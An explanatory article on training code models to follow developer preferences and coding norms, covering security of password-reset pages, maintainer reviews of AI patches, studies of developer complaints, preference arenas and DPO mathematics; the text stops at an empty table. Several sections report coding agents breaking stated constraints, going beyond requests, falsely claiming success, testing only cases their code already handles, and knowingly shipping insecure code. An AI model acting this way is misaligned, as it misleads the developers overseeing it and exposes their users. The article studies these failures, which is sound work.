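# Training code models to follow developer preferences and ethical norms

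## What does it mean for a code model to follow preferences and norms?

A code model is a language model that writes, completes or edits software. A programmer describes a task in ordinary language and gets code back. A coding agent is a code model that can also run commands, change files and work through a task in many steps. Companies train code models above all to produce code that works. But most tasks have many working solutions, and programmers strongly prefer some to others. A developer preference is what a programmer would choose between two pieces of code or two ways of working. Some working solutions are also bad for people who will never see the code, such as the customers whose passwords it handles. A coding norm is a standard that people expect code or its author to meet whether or not the user asks for it.

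Preferences and norms overlap a good deal, since few programmers want to ship insecure code, but a model can satisfy one while failing the other.

### How a code model is made

The first stage is pretraining, in which a neural network processes a vast amount of existing text and code and is adjusted to predict what comes next. For example, a function called `median` should return the middle value of a list of numbers. Given the line `def median(numbers):`, a pretrained model continues with code that resembles what people have published, including their mistakes. The next line will probably sort the list, but if many programmers forgot that a list of even length has two middle values, the model will often leave that case out too. As an example of the scale, the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes an openly released code model from Alibaba that was trained on GitHub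 code in 370 programming languages and on many pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainer reviews before merging.

A pretrained model continues text, which is different from answering a request. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches it to answer. Trainers collect requests paired with good answers, such as "write a function that returns the median" followed by a correct function, and train the model to imitate the answers. The Qwen Team had a second agent play the user and try to run any code an answer proposed. The team discarded answers that did not help the user make progress.

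Imitation gives the model examples of acceptable answers but little information about which of two acceptable answers is better. Trainers therefore use preference pairs, which are two answers to the same request with one marked as better. For example, one answer might call the `median` function in Python's standard library while the other rebuilds it in twelve lines. Both are correct, and a judge marks the short one as better. Training on many such pairs makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. Some methods use the pairs to train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers as a judge would. The judge can be a person or a model. The Qwen Team sampled several answers to each request, had a model compare every possible pair on accuracy, usefulness and style, and then fine-tuned on the ranked results.

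The remaining ingredient is the verifiable reward, a training score that a program computes. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, and the procedure makes high-scoring attempts more likely. If `median` passes three tests out of four, it might score 0.75. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, used nearly this rule on a large open-weight model. Their reward is the share of target checks passed, but it falls to zero if the change breaks any test of behaviour that worked before. Programmers dislike tools that fix one thing and break another, and this rule builds that preference into the reward.

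Ordinary tests can't check much of what programmers like, such as sensible variable names. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding agent from the company behind the Cursor code editor, so its training included separate rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for habits such as writing a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. The team added more as new habits appeared. At one point the model began leaving long stretches of its reasoning in code comments, which doesn't lower test scores but makes the file much harder to read.

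Trainers can add a norm at any stage of training, though they have to do so deliberately. Preferences and norms therefore don't belong to separate stages, with preference pairs teaching one and tests teaching the other. The Qwen Team, for example, filtered its fine-tuning data for security, and its later reinforcement learning included tasks prone to vulnerabilities, with checks on both security and function.

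### Four things a model might follow

Suppose a developer types, "Add a page where users can reset their password by email." A model could follow the literal instruction, the developer's intention, the developer's preference, or a norm that protects people outside the conversation, and each would lead to a different response.

Taken literally, the instruction requires a form, an email and a way to set a new password. A page that emails a link ending in `/reset?user=4812` meets those requirements, but anyone who changes the number can reset somebody else's password.

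The developer wants the account's owner, and nobody else, to get back in, so the link has to carry a long random code that works once and soon expires. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) illustrates the gap between what people request and what they mean with King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Gabriel argues that an AI system may need to understand culture and institutions to recover what people mean. Programmers leave a lot unstated. In the tasks that the Cursor Research Team drew from its own engineers' sessions, the median request was 390 characters long, against 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks it compared.

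A developer can have a preference between two pages that both meet the intention. Suppose one reuses the project's existing mail function and looks like its other forms, while the other brings in a new library and also rewrites the login page. Almost any developer would pick the first because it fits the project, but hardly any would have thought to say so beforehand. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's published account of the values it trains for, Askell and Carlsmith call such unstated standards "background desiderata" and give the example of staying in the programming language the user is already using. They distinguish these from a user's final goals. Someone who asks for one bug fix probably wants the whole program to work, so the model should point out other bugs it notices, though not necessarily fix them.

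The norm matters when a visitor enters an email address that has no account. Many developers would like the page to reply "No account with that address", so that a customer who has mistyped finds out at once. In its *Forgot Password Cheat Sheet*, the security organisation OWASP instead advises returning the same message, after the same delay, whether or not the account exists. Otherwise a stranger can enter addresses and learn who has an account, which on a clinic's website is a leak of private information. The rule protects people who did not write the request and will not review the code.

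Timing flaws are easy to miss. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) describes a coding agent that wrote a password-checking function for Django, a widely used web framework. The function worked correctly, but it returned immediately when an account had no usable password. The secure version does the work of a check anyway to keep the response time nearly constant. An attacker could use the difference in timing to work out which usernames exist.

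A code model may follow one norm that the request doesn't mention and miss another. Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code*, asked five AI coding assistants for a small web application with registration and login. All five wrote database queries in the form that blocks injected commands, but none added a lockout after repeated wrong passwords. When the word "secure" was added to the request, one did, and with explicit rules from the US standards institute NIST, four did. The test covered only five tools and one small application, so the exact counts should not be given much weight. Even the plainest request also asked for something "production-ready", which arguably includes a lockout. If so, the assistants missed an intention as well as a norm, and the border between the two is not sharp.

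Ignorance only partly explains why agents write insecure code. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) examined deployed applications that people had built largely by prompting an AI, and found at least one vulnerability in 91% of them. Some security requirements were never raised, some were lost during development, and others were set aside to get the application working. Agents often recognised a risk and shipped the insecure code anyway.

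For the random code in the link, the norm seems to be only a preference the developer would have after thinking harder, since any developer who understood the attack would want the fix. That account works less well for the error message. A developer could understand that the helpful wording exposes customers and still want it because it reduces support calls. Gabriel draws on Hume to make the general point that a person can be fully informed and reason well about means while pursuing ends that harm others. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) therefore asks whether a system should answer to its user's preferences alone or also to the interests of other people.

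Preferences can still be useful evidence about norms. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so preferences carry information about all of these but are a poor final target. For example, a preference pair captures the norm if an experienced security reviewer marks the page with the uniform message as better, but not if a hurried developer marks the other one.

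AI companies have had to decide whose interests count and whose instructions take priority. Askell and Carlsmith separate "principals", whose instructions the model should give weight to, from third parties, whose interests it should weigh without taking orders from them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a ranking of instructions by authority, with a small set of rules that no user can override and a larger set of defaults that users can change. The uniform message on a password-reset page would presumably be a default, because in an internal tool for a staff of ten, everybody knows who has an account and the friendlier wording hurts no one.

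### Safe, accountable and honest code

Norms for code are numerous, and three of them matter most here.

Code is safe if it has no flaws that an attacker can exploit. (In Anthropic's document, "broadly safe" instead describes a model that does not undermine human oversight of AI.) Code can pass tests of ordinary use and still be unsafe. For example, a password-reset page may build its link from the Host header, the part of a web request that names the site the visitor wants. The link is correct in normal use, but an attacker can request a reset for someone else's account with a false site name in the header. The victim then receives a genuine email whose link leads to the attacker's site. OWASP therefore tells developers to write the address into the code or check it against a list of trusted domains.

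Code is accountable if people can trace it to a source and to a person who answers for it. If the routine that generates the random codes came almost word for word from another project, the record should show which project and under what licence. If the page later leaks accounts, it should be clear who approved the page. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2024) warn in *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* that without clear accountability, companies may be slow to resolve the problem when faulty generated code leads to a breach. A model can help by naming its sources and labelling its own contributions, but however well it has been trained, a person or a firm has to answer for the result.

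Code is honest when its behavior matches its names, its comments, and its author's description of it. A function named `send_reset_email` ought to send an email, and a comment that says links expire after fifteen minutes ought to have an expiry check near it. A coding agent also reports on its work, and a false or overconfident report of success is called overselling. A report can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Mehta and colleagues list testing only the cases that the implementation already handles among the common failures of coding agents. An agent that does this can truthfully report that all tests pass, but the result is very little evidence that the code works. Askell and Carlsmith discuss a user who wants code edited so that the tests stop failing. If the model finds no good general solution, it should tell the user instead of writing code that treats the tests as special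 cases.

A page can meet one of these norms and fail another. For example, the comment "links are guessable, fix before launch" in the code for a password reset page honestly discloses a flaw, but the page is still unsafe.

### The five goals of 2024

Researchers came to these questions fairly late. In a 2024 survey of the field, Jiang and colleagues wrote that the alignment of code models, meaning their agreement with human intentions and values, "has not been extensively explored". They proposed five goals under the acronym GREST (green, responsibility, efficiency, safety and trustworthiness) and listed concrete measures for each.

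| Goal | Measures that concern the code | Measures that concern the model or its maker |
|---|---|---|
| Green | none specific to the code | renewable energy, hardware recycling, lower training emissions |
| Responsibility | compliance with copyright and other law | user education, assessment of social impact |
| Efficiency | metrics for the efficiency of the output | caching, parallel processing, streamlined models |
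| Safety | audits of generated code for vulnerabilities | limits on who has access, checks on prompts |
| Trustworthiness | reliability, testing, documentation | use of customer feedback, explanations of how the model generates code |

The scheme mixes properties of the code with properties of the model and the company behind it. That is fine for a list of a company's responsibilities but confusing for a list of training goals, because training on preferences can change what a model writes but not whether the company recycles its servers. Even "efficiency" refers mostly to the cost of running the model, and hardly at all to the speed of the programs it writes.

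The survey doesn't list honest reporting separately either. The closest items are transparency and clear communication about what a model can do. The omission was reasonable at the time, when code models mostly produced code and had little work of their own to report on. In one result the survey cites, the best model resolved 1.96% of a set of real GitHub issues.

Research on the training itself has grown quickly since. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey from a large group of mostly Chinese universities and companies, has a chapter of about forty pages on alignment and another of seventeen on the safety of code models. But most of the alignment chapter covers fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to make models better at coding tasks, with shorter parts on security and on rewards for code quality. The safety chapter discusses licences, bias and privacy,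 mainly in relation to what goes into the pretraining data.

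## What do developers want besides code that passes its tests?

A maintainer can turn down a pull request that passes every test, because the code is bloated, ignores the project's conventions or fixes the wrong thing. In a March 2026 study by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 pull requests written by AI agents. They would not have merged about half of those that passed the tests.

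### Passing the tests and getting merged

The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from public software projects. A program runs tests on each attempted fix, and a model's score is the share of issues whose fixes pass. METR took fixes from five models, the oldest from 2024, and gave them to maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, who reviewed the code on GitHub much as they normally would. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written the code. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which made the review slightly more lenient than usual.

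Reviewers are inconsistent, so they may reject even good patches. To correct for this, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR used that rate as a baseline and divided the agents' acceptance rates by it. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its corrected rate is 50%. With this correction, models' test scores were on average 24 percentage points higher than their acceptance rates. Without it, the gap was 35 points.

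The correction assumes that a reviewer is as likely to reject a good patch from an agent as one from a person, which is hard to check. For instance, a maintainer may have remembered some of the human patches, which would make the agents look worse.

The 68% is also evidence about preferences. The same maintainers judged the human patches to be, on average, about 90% of the way to being mergeable. So they mostly agreed with the original reviewers on substance and disagreed about the final details. On those details, there may be no single developer preference for a model to learn, because two competent maintainers of the same project want slightly different things.

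The maintainers also gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't fix the problem or broke something else, which means the tests had missed an ordinary bug. Others worked but were verbose or departed from the project's standards. The rates of these two kinds of failure don't rise and fall together. GPT-5 passed the tests about as often as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but its code quality was substantially worse. Maintainers accepted a barely larger share of patches from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though many fixes that would have failed the tests with the older model now fell short only on quality.

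The opposite error, in which a fix that a maintainer would accept fails the tests, seems rare. METR had maintainers review a small set of failed patches covering 27 issues, and they found one issue where a valid fix had failed the tests.

METR doesn't claim the result shows the best that agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again, and METR expects that better prompting would remove many of the quality problems. The study covers three of the benchmark's twelve projects. Its newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, and coding agents have improved a great deal since then, so "about half" describes an earlier generation. It is unclear whether the gap is closing. Maintainers' scores rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference is indistinguishable from zero if one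 counts only the models that led the field when they came out.

### What developers complain about

METR's maintainers saw only finished patches, but a developer who works alongside an agent also sees how it produces them, and often objects while it works. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gathered such objections from 20,574 sessions that developers had made public. The agents ran either inside a code editor or from the command line, which people tend to use to hand over larger jobs.

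The language model GPT-5.4 did the first reading. It read each session as a whole, since a complaint in the eighth message may only make sense given an instruction in the third. It was instructed to count something as a breakdown only if the developer had corrected the agent or pushed back, and it wrote a short record of each breakdown with word-for-word quotations. In a second pass, the model checked whether the quotations supported each record, which cut the number of records by nearly half, from 29,896 to 16,118.

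The discarded records are a reason to be cautious about using models to judge what developers want. In about two fifths of them, the model had criticised the agent for something the developer never objected to. Most of the others relied on facts that weren't in the log, such as edits made outside the chat.

Two people then checked 200 of the surviving records and judged 93% of them genuine. Annotators also read 30 sessions to check how much the procedure missed, and rated its coverage at 1.77 out of 2 on average. GPT-5.4 sorted the episodes into types. On a sample of 100, its labels for what went wrong matched the experts' labels 84% of the time.

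| What the agent did | All episodes | In an editor | On the command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke a constraint the developer had stated | 38% | 32% | 49% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27% | 28% | 24% |
| Misreported its own work | 23% | 20% | 27% |
| Wrote faulty code | 18% | 23% | 8% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or the problem | 12% | 13% | 9% |
| Went beyond the request | 10% | 12% | 8% |
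| Issued a malformed command | 3% | 2% | 4% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because an episode can have several labels.

In the largest category, developers had told the agent what they wanted and it did something else. One developer asked for a minimal database change to allow empty values in a single column, and the agent expanded it into a full migration workflow. Others had to repeat instructions to stop asking for confirmation, or to mark tasks as done only after the developer had approved them. Many of these instructions concern how the agent works, so a test of the finished code would never detect that the agent had ignored them.

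Misread intent is closer to the gap between what developers request and what they intend. For example, a developer asked whether a page of memes could be paginated. The agent made the page load more items as the user scrolled and called this pagination, so the developer had to ask how to get to the next page. In 44% of episodes of this type, the request left out something important, and the agent made a reasonable but wrong guess about it. Sometimes the agent saw a request the developer hadn't made. One developer asked why a slide was showing in landscape format. The agent took the question as a complaint and changed the format, but the developer wanted the whole presentation in landscape.

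The false reports were mostly premature claims of success. For example, a developer asked an agent to verify, item by item, that a task was complete and the feature worked. The agent reported that all ten items were in place, but the developer's next message was an error about a missing database column.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell. Faulty code made up a shrinking share of them, while broken constraints and false reports made up a growing share. This suggests that agents improved faster at writing correct code than at following instructions and describing the result, though they didn't necessarily make more false reports. Tang and colleagues say this may be because training can easily reward code for passing tests, while obedience to a developer's constraints and honest reporting are harder to measure. The models, the tools and the kinds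 of work all changed over the same months, so the logs aren't enough to show whether this is the reason.

About 90% of the episodes wasted developers' effort and reduced their trust but did not damage the software or its surroundings, partly because developers were watching. In the small fraction of episodes with a logged resolution, the agent corrected itself without prompting only 3% of the time.

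Tang and colleagues deliberately left out silent rejection, where a developer deletes the agent's code or repairs it by hand without mentioning it. They also left out anything deeper than instructions and intentions, including preferences and values, because a chat log can't reliably show them. Developers who spot a small bug in an editor are likely to fix it without comment, but they tend to reply when an agent ignores an explicit rule. Leaving out silent rejection therefore means the table probably understates how common faulty code is relative to broken constraints.

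### What developers keep

Silent rejection leaves traces in the code. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected developers' conversations with agents and the commits (changes saved to a project's history) that followed. The developers had opted into a tool that logs both. By September 2026 the collection held almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public projects. For each session they could match cleanly to a commit, the researchers replayed every edit the agent had made, line by line, and checked which lines remained in the commit.

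About 59% of the code that agents produced survived. Developers deleted about 30% before committing, and the agents themselves rewrote a smaller part. Most of the deletions were real rejections. In a hand check of 100 deleted pieces, 92 did not reappear in the commit in any form.

The survival figure has risen quickly. It was 44% in the abstract of *SWE-chat* for the ICML machine-learning conference, which covers the first 6,000 sessions. Better agents may explain part of the rise, but the number of projects also more than tripled and the mix of agents changed. Both figures are probably too high for developers in general, because the data leaves out sessions where someone abandoned the agent's work entirely and made no commit. About 16% of the sessions also come from the project of the company that makes the logging tool.

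Developers pushed back after roughly 46% of their prompts in sessions with Claude Code, the most common agent in the data. The figure is 50% if it includes the times they interrupted the agent while it was working. Baumann and colleagues define pushback broadly, as rejections, reports that something is broken, and corrections, which include a developer changing direction halfway through a task, so these figures are not error rates. A small language model applied the labels, and on 100 messages that people had also labelled, it distinguished pushback from ordinary conversation correctly 79% of the time.

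The measured rate of pushback depends heavily on the definition. Tang and colleagues, whose data include 5,785 sessions from the earlier *SWE-chat* collection, found only about one episode for every twenty turns on the command line. They required a documented failure to follow an instruction or intention, and several complaints about the same failure could form one episode. A developer's change of mind would presumably count as pushback but not as an episode.

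Developers seem to decide much of what they want during the work. The most common type of user in *SWE-chat* is the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal throughout but issues precise corrections to how the agent carries it out. Claude Code stopped to ask a clarifying question in about 3% of turns, so a developer often states a preference only after seeing code that violates it.

Developers sometimes keep code they haven't read closely, so the share of an agent's code that survives is an imperfect measure of their preferences. It is appealing for measurement and training because it requires no extra effort from anyone. In sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the committed code, 65% of its output survived, compared with 56% where the developer wrote part of it. The researchers note that the difference may reflect code closer to what developers wanted or less scrutiny. Their security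 scan makes less scrutiny harder to dismiss as an explanation. Commits from the sessions where the agent wrote nearly everything introduced 0.47 flagged weaknesses per thousand lines, about three times the rate in the shared sessions.

### Choosing between two answers

A commit shows what a developer did with one suggested answer, but not what they would have done with a different one. Offering two suggestions at once lets developers choose between them. Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Copilot Arena*, built this comparison into an extension for Visual Studio Code, a popular editor. As the programmer types, the extension shows two suggested continuations from different models, one above the other. The programmer can press Tab to accept the upper one, press Shift and Tab together to accept the lower one, or keep typing to accept neither. Each acceptance counts as a vote and yields a preference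 pair.

The extension avoids some obvious biases by showing the models' suggestions in random order and waiting until both are ready, so that the faster model gains no advantage. Over three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes on ten models, and the median vote came seven seconds after the suggestions appeared. Users voted on only a small fraction of the more than 4.5 million suggestions served in that time, and they were less likely to accept a suggestion the longer they waited for it.

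To turn votes into a ranking, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for paired contests. It gives every model a strength. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

and the procedure picks the strengths that best fit the recorded votes. Equal strengths give each side a 50% chance, and a lead of 0.4 gives about 60%. The formula assumes that one number sums up how much people like a model, whatever the work.

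The resulting order was almost unrelated to the order on three standard coding benchmarks. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was at most 0.10. It was 0.62 with a ranking based on people's votes on coding questions in a chat window. With only ten models these numbers are imprecise, but the contrast fits METR's finding that the qualities people value in code are partly different from those that tests check.

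Chi and colleagues then checked whether each model's win rate against every other model depended on the kind of task. They compared building the visible pages and server side of applications with designing algorithms like those in programming contests. Of 90 possible changes in win rate, 28 were large, meaning more than about 17 percentage points. Only 6 were large when they compared Python with all other programming languages, and 16 were large when they compared different lengths of surrounding code.

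A model that programmers like in Python will probably please them in another language too, but a model they like for algorithms may not please them on a web page. Some of the 28 changes must be noise, however, because each pair of models got few votes. Algorithm problems were 18% of the data, and ten models make 45 pairs, which leaves about 46 votes per pair. The comparison also shows only that the favourite model changed, not what programmers disliked in the loser's code.

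Seven seconds is long enough to read a few lines of code but too short to judge a whole program, so *BIGCODEARENA* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) lets people run the code before they vote. A user types a request on a website, two anonymous models each write a program, and the site runs both and shows the results side by side. The user can try both programs, edit the code and ask for changes before voting for one, for a tie or for "both bad". In one example, two models each wrote a photo gallery. Both looked reasonable as code, but on screen one was an attractive working grid and the other clearly fell short. From more than 14,000 conversations, the researchers kept 4,731 votes where the user had run code and exchanged at least two rounds of messages.

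Programming language seemed to matter somewhat more here than in Copilot Arena. OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-mini won most often in widely used languages such as Python and Java, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro had the highest win rate in Rust. But Rust requests were rare, and the analysis includes any model with at least three conversations in a language, so the Rust result may rest on very few votes. It is a weak reason to doubt the much smaller effect of language in Copilot Arena. The leading models stayed ahead across topics, though some models were especially strong in particular areas, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet in artistic programs. All the models in both arenas are now old, so the rankings are out of date, but preferences may well still vary with the task in the same way.

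Running code often gives a judge information that reading it doesn't. Zhuo and colleagues asked 15 AI models to predict the human votes, first from the conversation and code alone and then with the code's output as well, including screenshots. Thirteen improved. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 55% to 64%, and Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 55% to 72% on requests for diagrams. The other two, both InternVL models, got worse, apparently because they handled the added images badly.

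The voters had seen the programs run, so a judge that also sees them run should agree with the voters more often. The experiment shows that people's votes depend on how a program looks and behaves. It did not measure how the same people would have voted from the code alone, or whether running a program helps them vote more wisely.

Even with everything on screen, people don't always agree. Two experienced programmers repeated 470 of the comparisons without seeing the original votes. One matched those votes 80% of the time and the other 86%, and they agreed with each other 83% of the time. Often both programs ran properly but handled odd inputs or error messages differently, and the verdict depended on what the judge happened to try. As with METR's maintainers, part of the disagreement probably reflects real differences in what people want.

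### What a choice can reveal

Developers' behaviour is good evidence only about qualities they can notice when they choose. In the earlier example of a password-reset page whose link ends in the user's account number, the code is short and tidy, so a programmer may well accept it within seven seconds. When someone runs it, the email arrives and the new password works. In BigCodeArena, 72% of the recorded sessions of clicking and typing in a program lasted thirty seconds or less, and few people would try changing the number in the link in that time. The developer might then commit the page and never complain about it. Each of these records would wrongly count as a preference for the insecure version, and none would include the customers whose accounts it exposes.

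The signals that are easiest to collect also explain the least. A keypress in Copilot Arena shows which suggestion a developer chose, but the reason could be correctness, brevity or a familiar variable name. METR's maintainers wrote down their reasons, so their reviews can be used to separate bugs from bad style, but four people working through GitHub can't produce as much data as an extension that collects it in the background. Complaints in chat are numerous and include reasons, but they come only from developers who thought it worth complaining.

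These studies also cover only developers who maintain well-known open-source projects, publish their conversations with agents, or try out free tools. Programmers at a bank, who work on old private code with rules about who may change what, could have quite different priorities.

To distinguish what developers want from what they merely accept, researchers would have to revisit the same code after someone has had to maintain it or an attacker has found it. Chi and colleagues suggest a more modest test for future work: measuring how long accepted code persists.

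## How does training on preferences change what a model writes?

For any request, a language model gives every possible answer a probability. It works one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of a whole program is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Training on preferences changes these probabilities. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes chosen answers more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) makes a better answer more likely relative to a worse one, though the better answer can still become less likely overall.

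### From choices to scores

Training adjusts a model to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the model does badly. The loss for SFT is

SFT loss = −log p(y⁺)

where y⁺ is the example answer, p(y⁺) is the probability the model gives it, and log is the natural logarithm. A probability of 0.3 gives a loss of 1.20, and a probability of 1 gives zero. Bad answers don't appear in the formula. They become less likely only because probabilities have to add up to 1.

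Preference pairs contain a bad answer too. The usual way to learn from them starts with the Bradley–Terry model, which the Copilot Arena researchers used to rank models by votes. Trainers use it to score single answers instead. With r(y) as the score of answer y, the same formula becomes

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A reward model learns its scores by minimising −log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)) over all the preference pairs, where y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ is the rejected one. This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same amount to both leaves it unchanged.

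Reinforcement learning then uses these scores as its reward. But a reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it learned from, so a model that drifts too far may produce answers that score well and are bad. The standard objective, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set it out, therefore includes a penalty for drifting. Training maximises

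average of r(y) − β × average of log(p(y) / p₀(y))

p₀ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. Both averages are over answers that the model in training writes. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as the model in training favours answers that were unlikely under the reference model. The constant β sets how much weight this divergence gets.

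This objective has an exact solution:

p*(y) = p₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its score. Suppose there are only three possible answers, with starting probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 and scores of 1, 0 and 0. With β = 1, the probabilities become 0.54, 0.13 and 0.33. Halving β allows more drift, and they become 0.76, 0.07 and 0.17.

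### How DPO removes the reward model

For a real model, Z is a sum over far too many answers to compute. Reinforcement learning approaches the solution by trial and error instead, which is expensive and often unstable. Rafailov and colleagues avoided this by rearranging the solution, so that it gives the score in terms of the probabilities:

r(y) = β log(p*(y) / p₀(y)) + β log Z

Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two scores. Z is the same for both answers to a request, so it cancels. Putting the difference into the reward model's loss, with the model in training in place of p*, gives

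DPO loss = −log σ( β log(p(y⁺) / p₀(y⁺)) − β log(p(y⁻) / p₀(y⁻)) )

Trainers can therefore skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the preference pairs, using its probabilities relative to the reference model's as the scores.

For example, suppose β is 0.1, the reference model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.3 and the rejected one 0.2, and training has so far changed these to 0.4 and 0.1.

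1. For the preferred answer, log(0.4 / 0.3) = 0.288.
2. For the rejected answer, log(0.1 / 0.2) = −0.693.
3. The difference is 0.981, and multiplying by β gives 0.098.
4. σ(0.098) = 0.5245, so the loss is −log 0.5245 = 0.645.

Before training, both ratios were 1 and the loss was −log 0.5 = 0.693, so the model has made a little progress.

Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with the strongest adjustments for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues tested the method on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, but not programming, using models of up to 6 billion parameters. It did at least as well as reinforcement learning. They also recommended fine-tuning the reference model on the preferred answers first if the pairs came from another source, which matters for the experiments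 below.

### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends on a gap, and a gap can widen while both probabilities fall. Yin, Ni and Yang (2026), in *Aligning with Human Coding Preferences for Improving Code Generation*, illustrate this with three possible answers that start at 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The data contain a single pair, which prefers the first answer to the second. With β = 0.1, the two losses for various divisions of the probability are:

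| Probabilities of the three answers | SFT loss | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 (start) | 1.20 | 0.69 |
| 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| 0.2, 0.001, 0.799 | 1.61 | 0.48 |
| 0.2, 0, 0.8 | 1.61 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) reaches zero loss only when the preferred answer has a probability of 1. Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches zero loss whenever the rejected answer's probability falls to 0 and the preferred answer keeps some probability. For example, DPO's loss is zero when the preferred answer has a probability of 0.2, the rejected answer 0 and other answers 0.8, even though the preferred answer is then less likely than it was at the start.

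The third answer is in no pair, so the data contain no information about whether it is good. When the three answers have probabilities of 0.2, 0 and 0.8, the third has gained probability relative to the reference model and the first has lost some. Under DPO's formula, the third answer now scores higher than the first, though nobody compared the two. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an earlier, more extreme example, in which the third answer's probability starts at zero and ends at 0.9. Reinforcement learning with the drift penalty can't produce this result, because its solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor, so an answer that starts at zero stays there.

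Whether this is harmful depends on the third answer. Suppose the request is for the `median` function from earlier. The first answer handles every list correctly, the second forgets lists of even length, and the third returns the mean by mistake. Then DPO is worse than no training, because it lowers the share of correct answers from 30% to 20%, while SFT makes every answer correct. Now suppose all three are correct and the aim is speed. The first sorts the list, the second repeatedly searches for the smallest remaining number, and the third finds the middle value without sorting everything. The third is the fastest, and DPO has made it the model's usual answer, while SFT has eliminated it.

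Yin and colleagues describe the second case as DPO "exploring" better solutions, which seems to overstate what DPO does. In reinforcement learning, a model explores by writing new answers and receiving scores for them. DPO on a fixed set of pairs doesn't score new answers, so the probability may go to a better answer or a worse one.

Training can move in the direction the example shows because models compute all their answers from shared parameters, so changing the probability of one answer also changes the probability of others. If a model had a separate setting for each of the three answers, every DPO step would raise the preferred answer's setting, lower the rejected answer's and leave the third alone, and the preferred answer would always gain probability. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found in *Unintentional Unalignment* that the preferred answer tends to lose more probability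 when the model's internal representations of the two answers are similar. When they trained small models to answer "No" rather than "Never", the probability of "No" in one model fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" became more likely. When they used DPO to teach Llama 3 8B to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74% to 33%.

When training lowers the probability of a rejected answer, most of that probability moves to whatever the model already favoured. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, named this the squeezing effect and showed that it is worst when the rejected answer was already unlikely. Training on pairs of answers written by people or other models is therefore riskier than training on pairs the model wrote itself. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* traces the effect to directions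 in which the loss curves steeply, and proposes a different way of taking training steps.

Yin and colleagues saw the same pattern in code. They tracked the probabilities of programs for 500 requests while training three small models. SFT raised the probability of the preferred program throughout. DPO lowered the probability of every tracked program, though the rejected ones fell most. The preferred program still lost probability when DPO came after SFT. In the efficiency task, some tracked programs were faster than the preferred one, and DPO made these less likely too. This casts some doubt on the idea that DPO finds better solutions, although the probability could have gone to other fast, untracked programs.

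### Six preferences in six small models

Yin and colleagues used this analysis to derive a rule for choosing a training method. SFT should be enough if a program can verify that an answer is as good as possible, which they considered true of correctness, security and freedom from "code smells" (signs of poor structure or style). SFT followed by DPO should do best if a better answer might always exist, which they considered true of efficiency, low complexity and conciseness.

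To test the rule, they used problems from APPS, a public collection of programming exercises with tests. They kept 500 problems for evaluation and built training pairs from another 4,500, using solutions written by people and by three larger code models. They then trained six openly available models of 1 to 7 billion parameters in three ways: SFT alone, DPO alone, and the two in sequence. Each model wrote five programs for each evaluation problem. They measured security on a separate benchmark.

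The results for the largest model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, are below. A problem counts as solved if at least one of the five programs passes every test and meets the criterion. To meet the criterion for efficiency, complexity or conciseness, a program must do better on that measure than a solution supplied with APPS.

| Measure | Before | SFT | DPO | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
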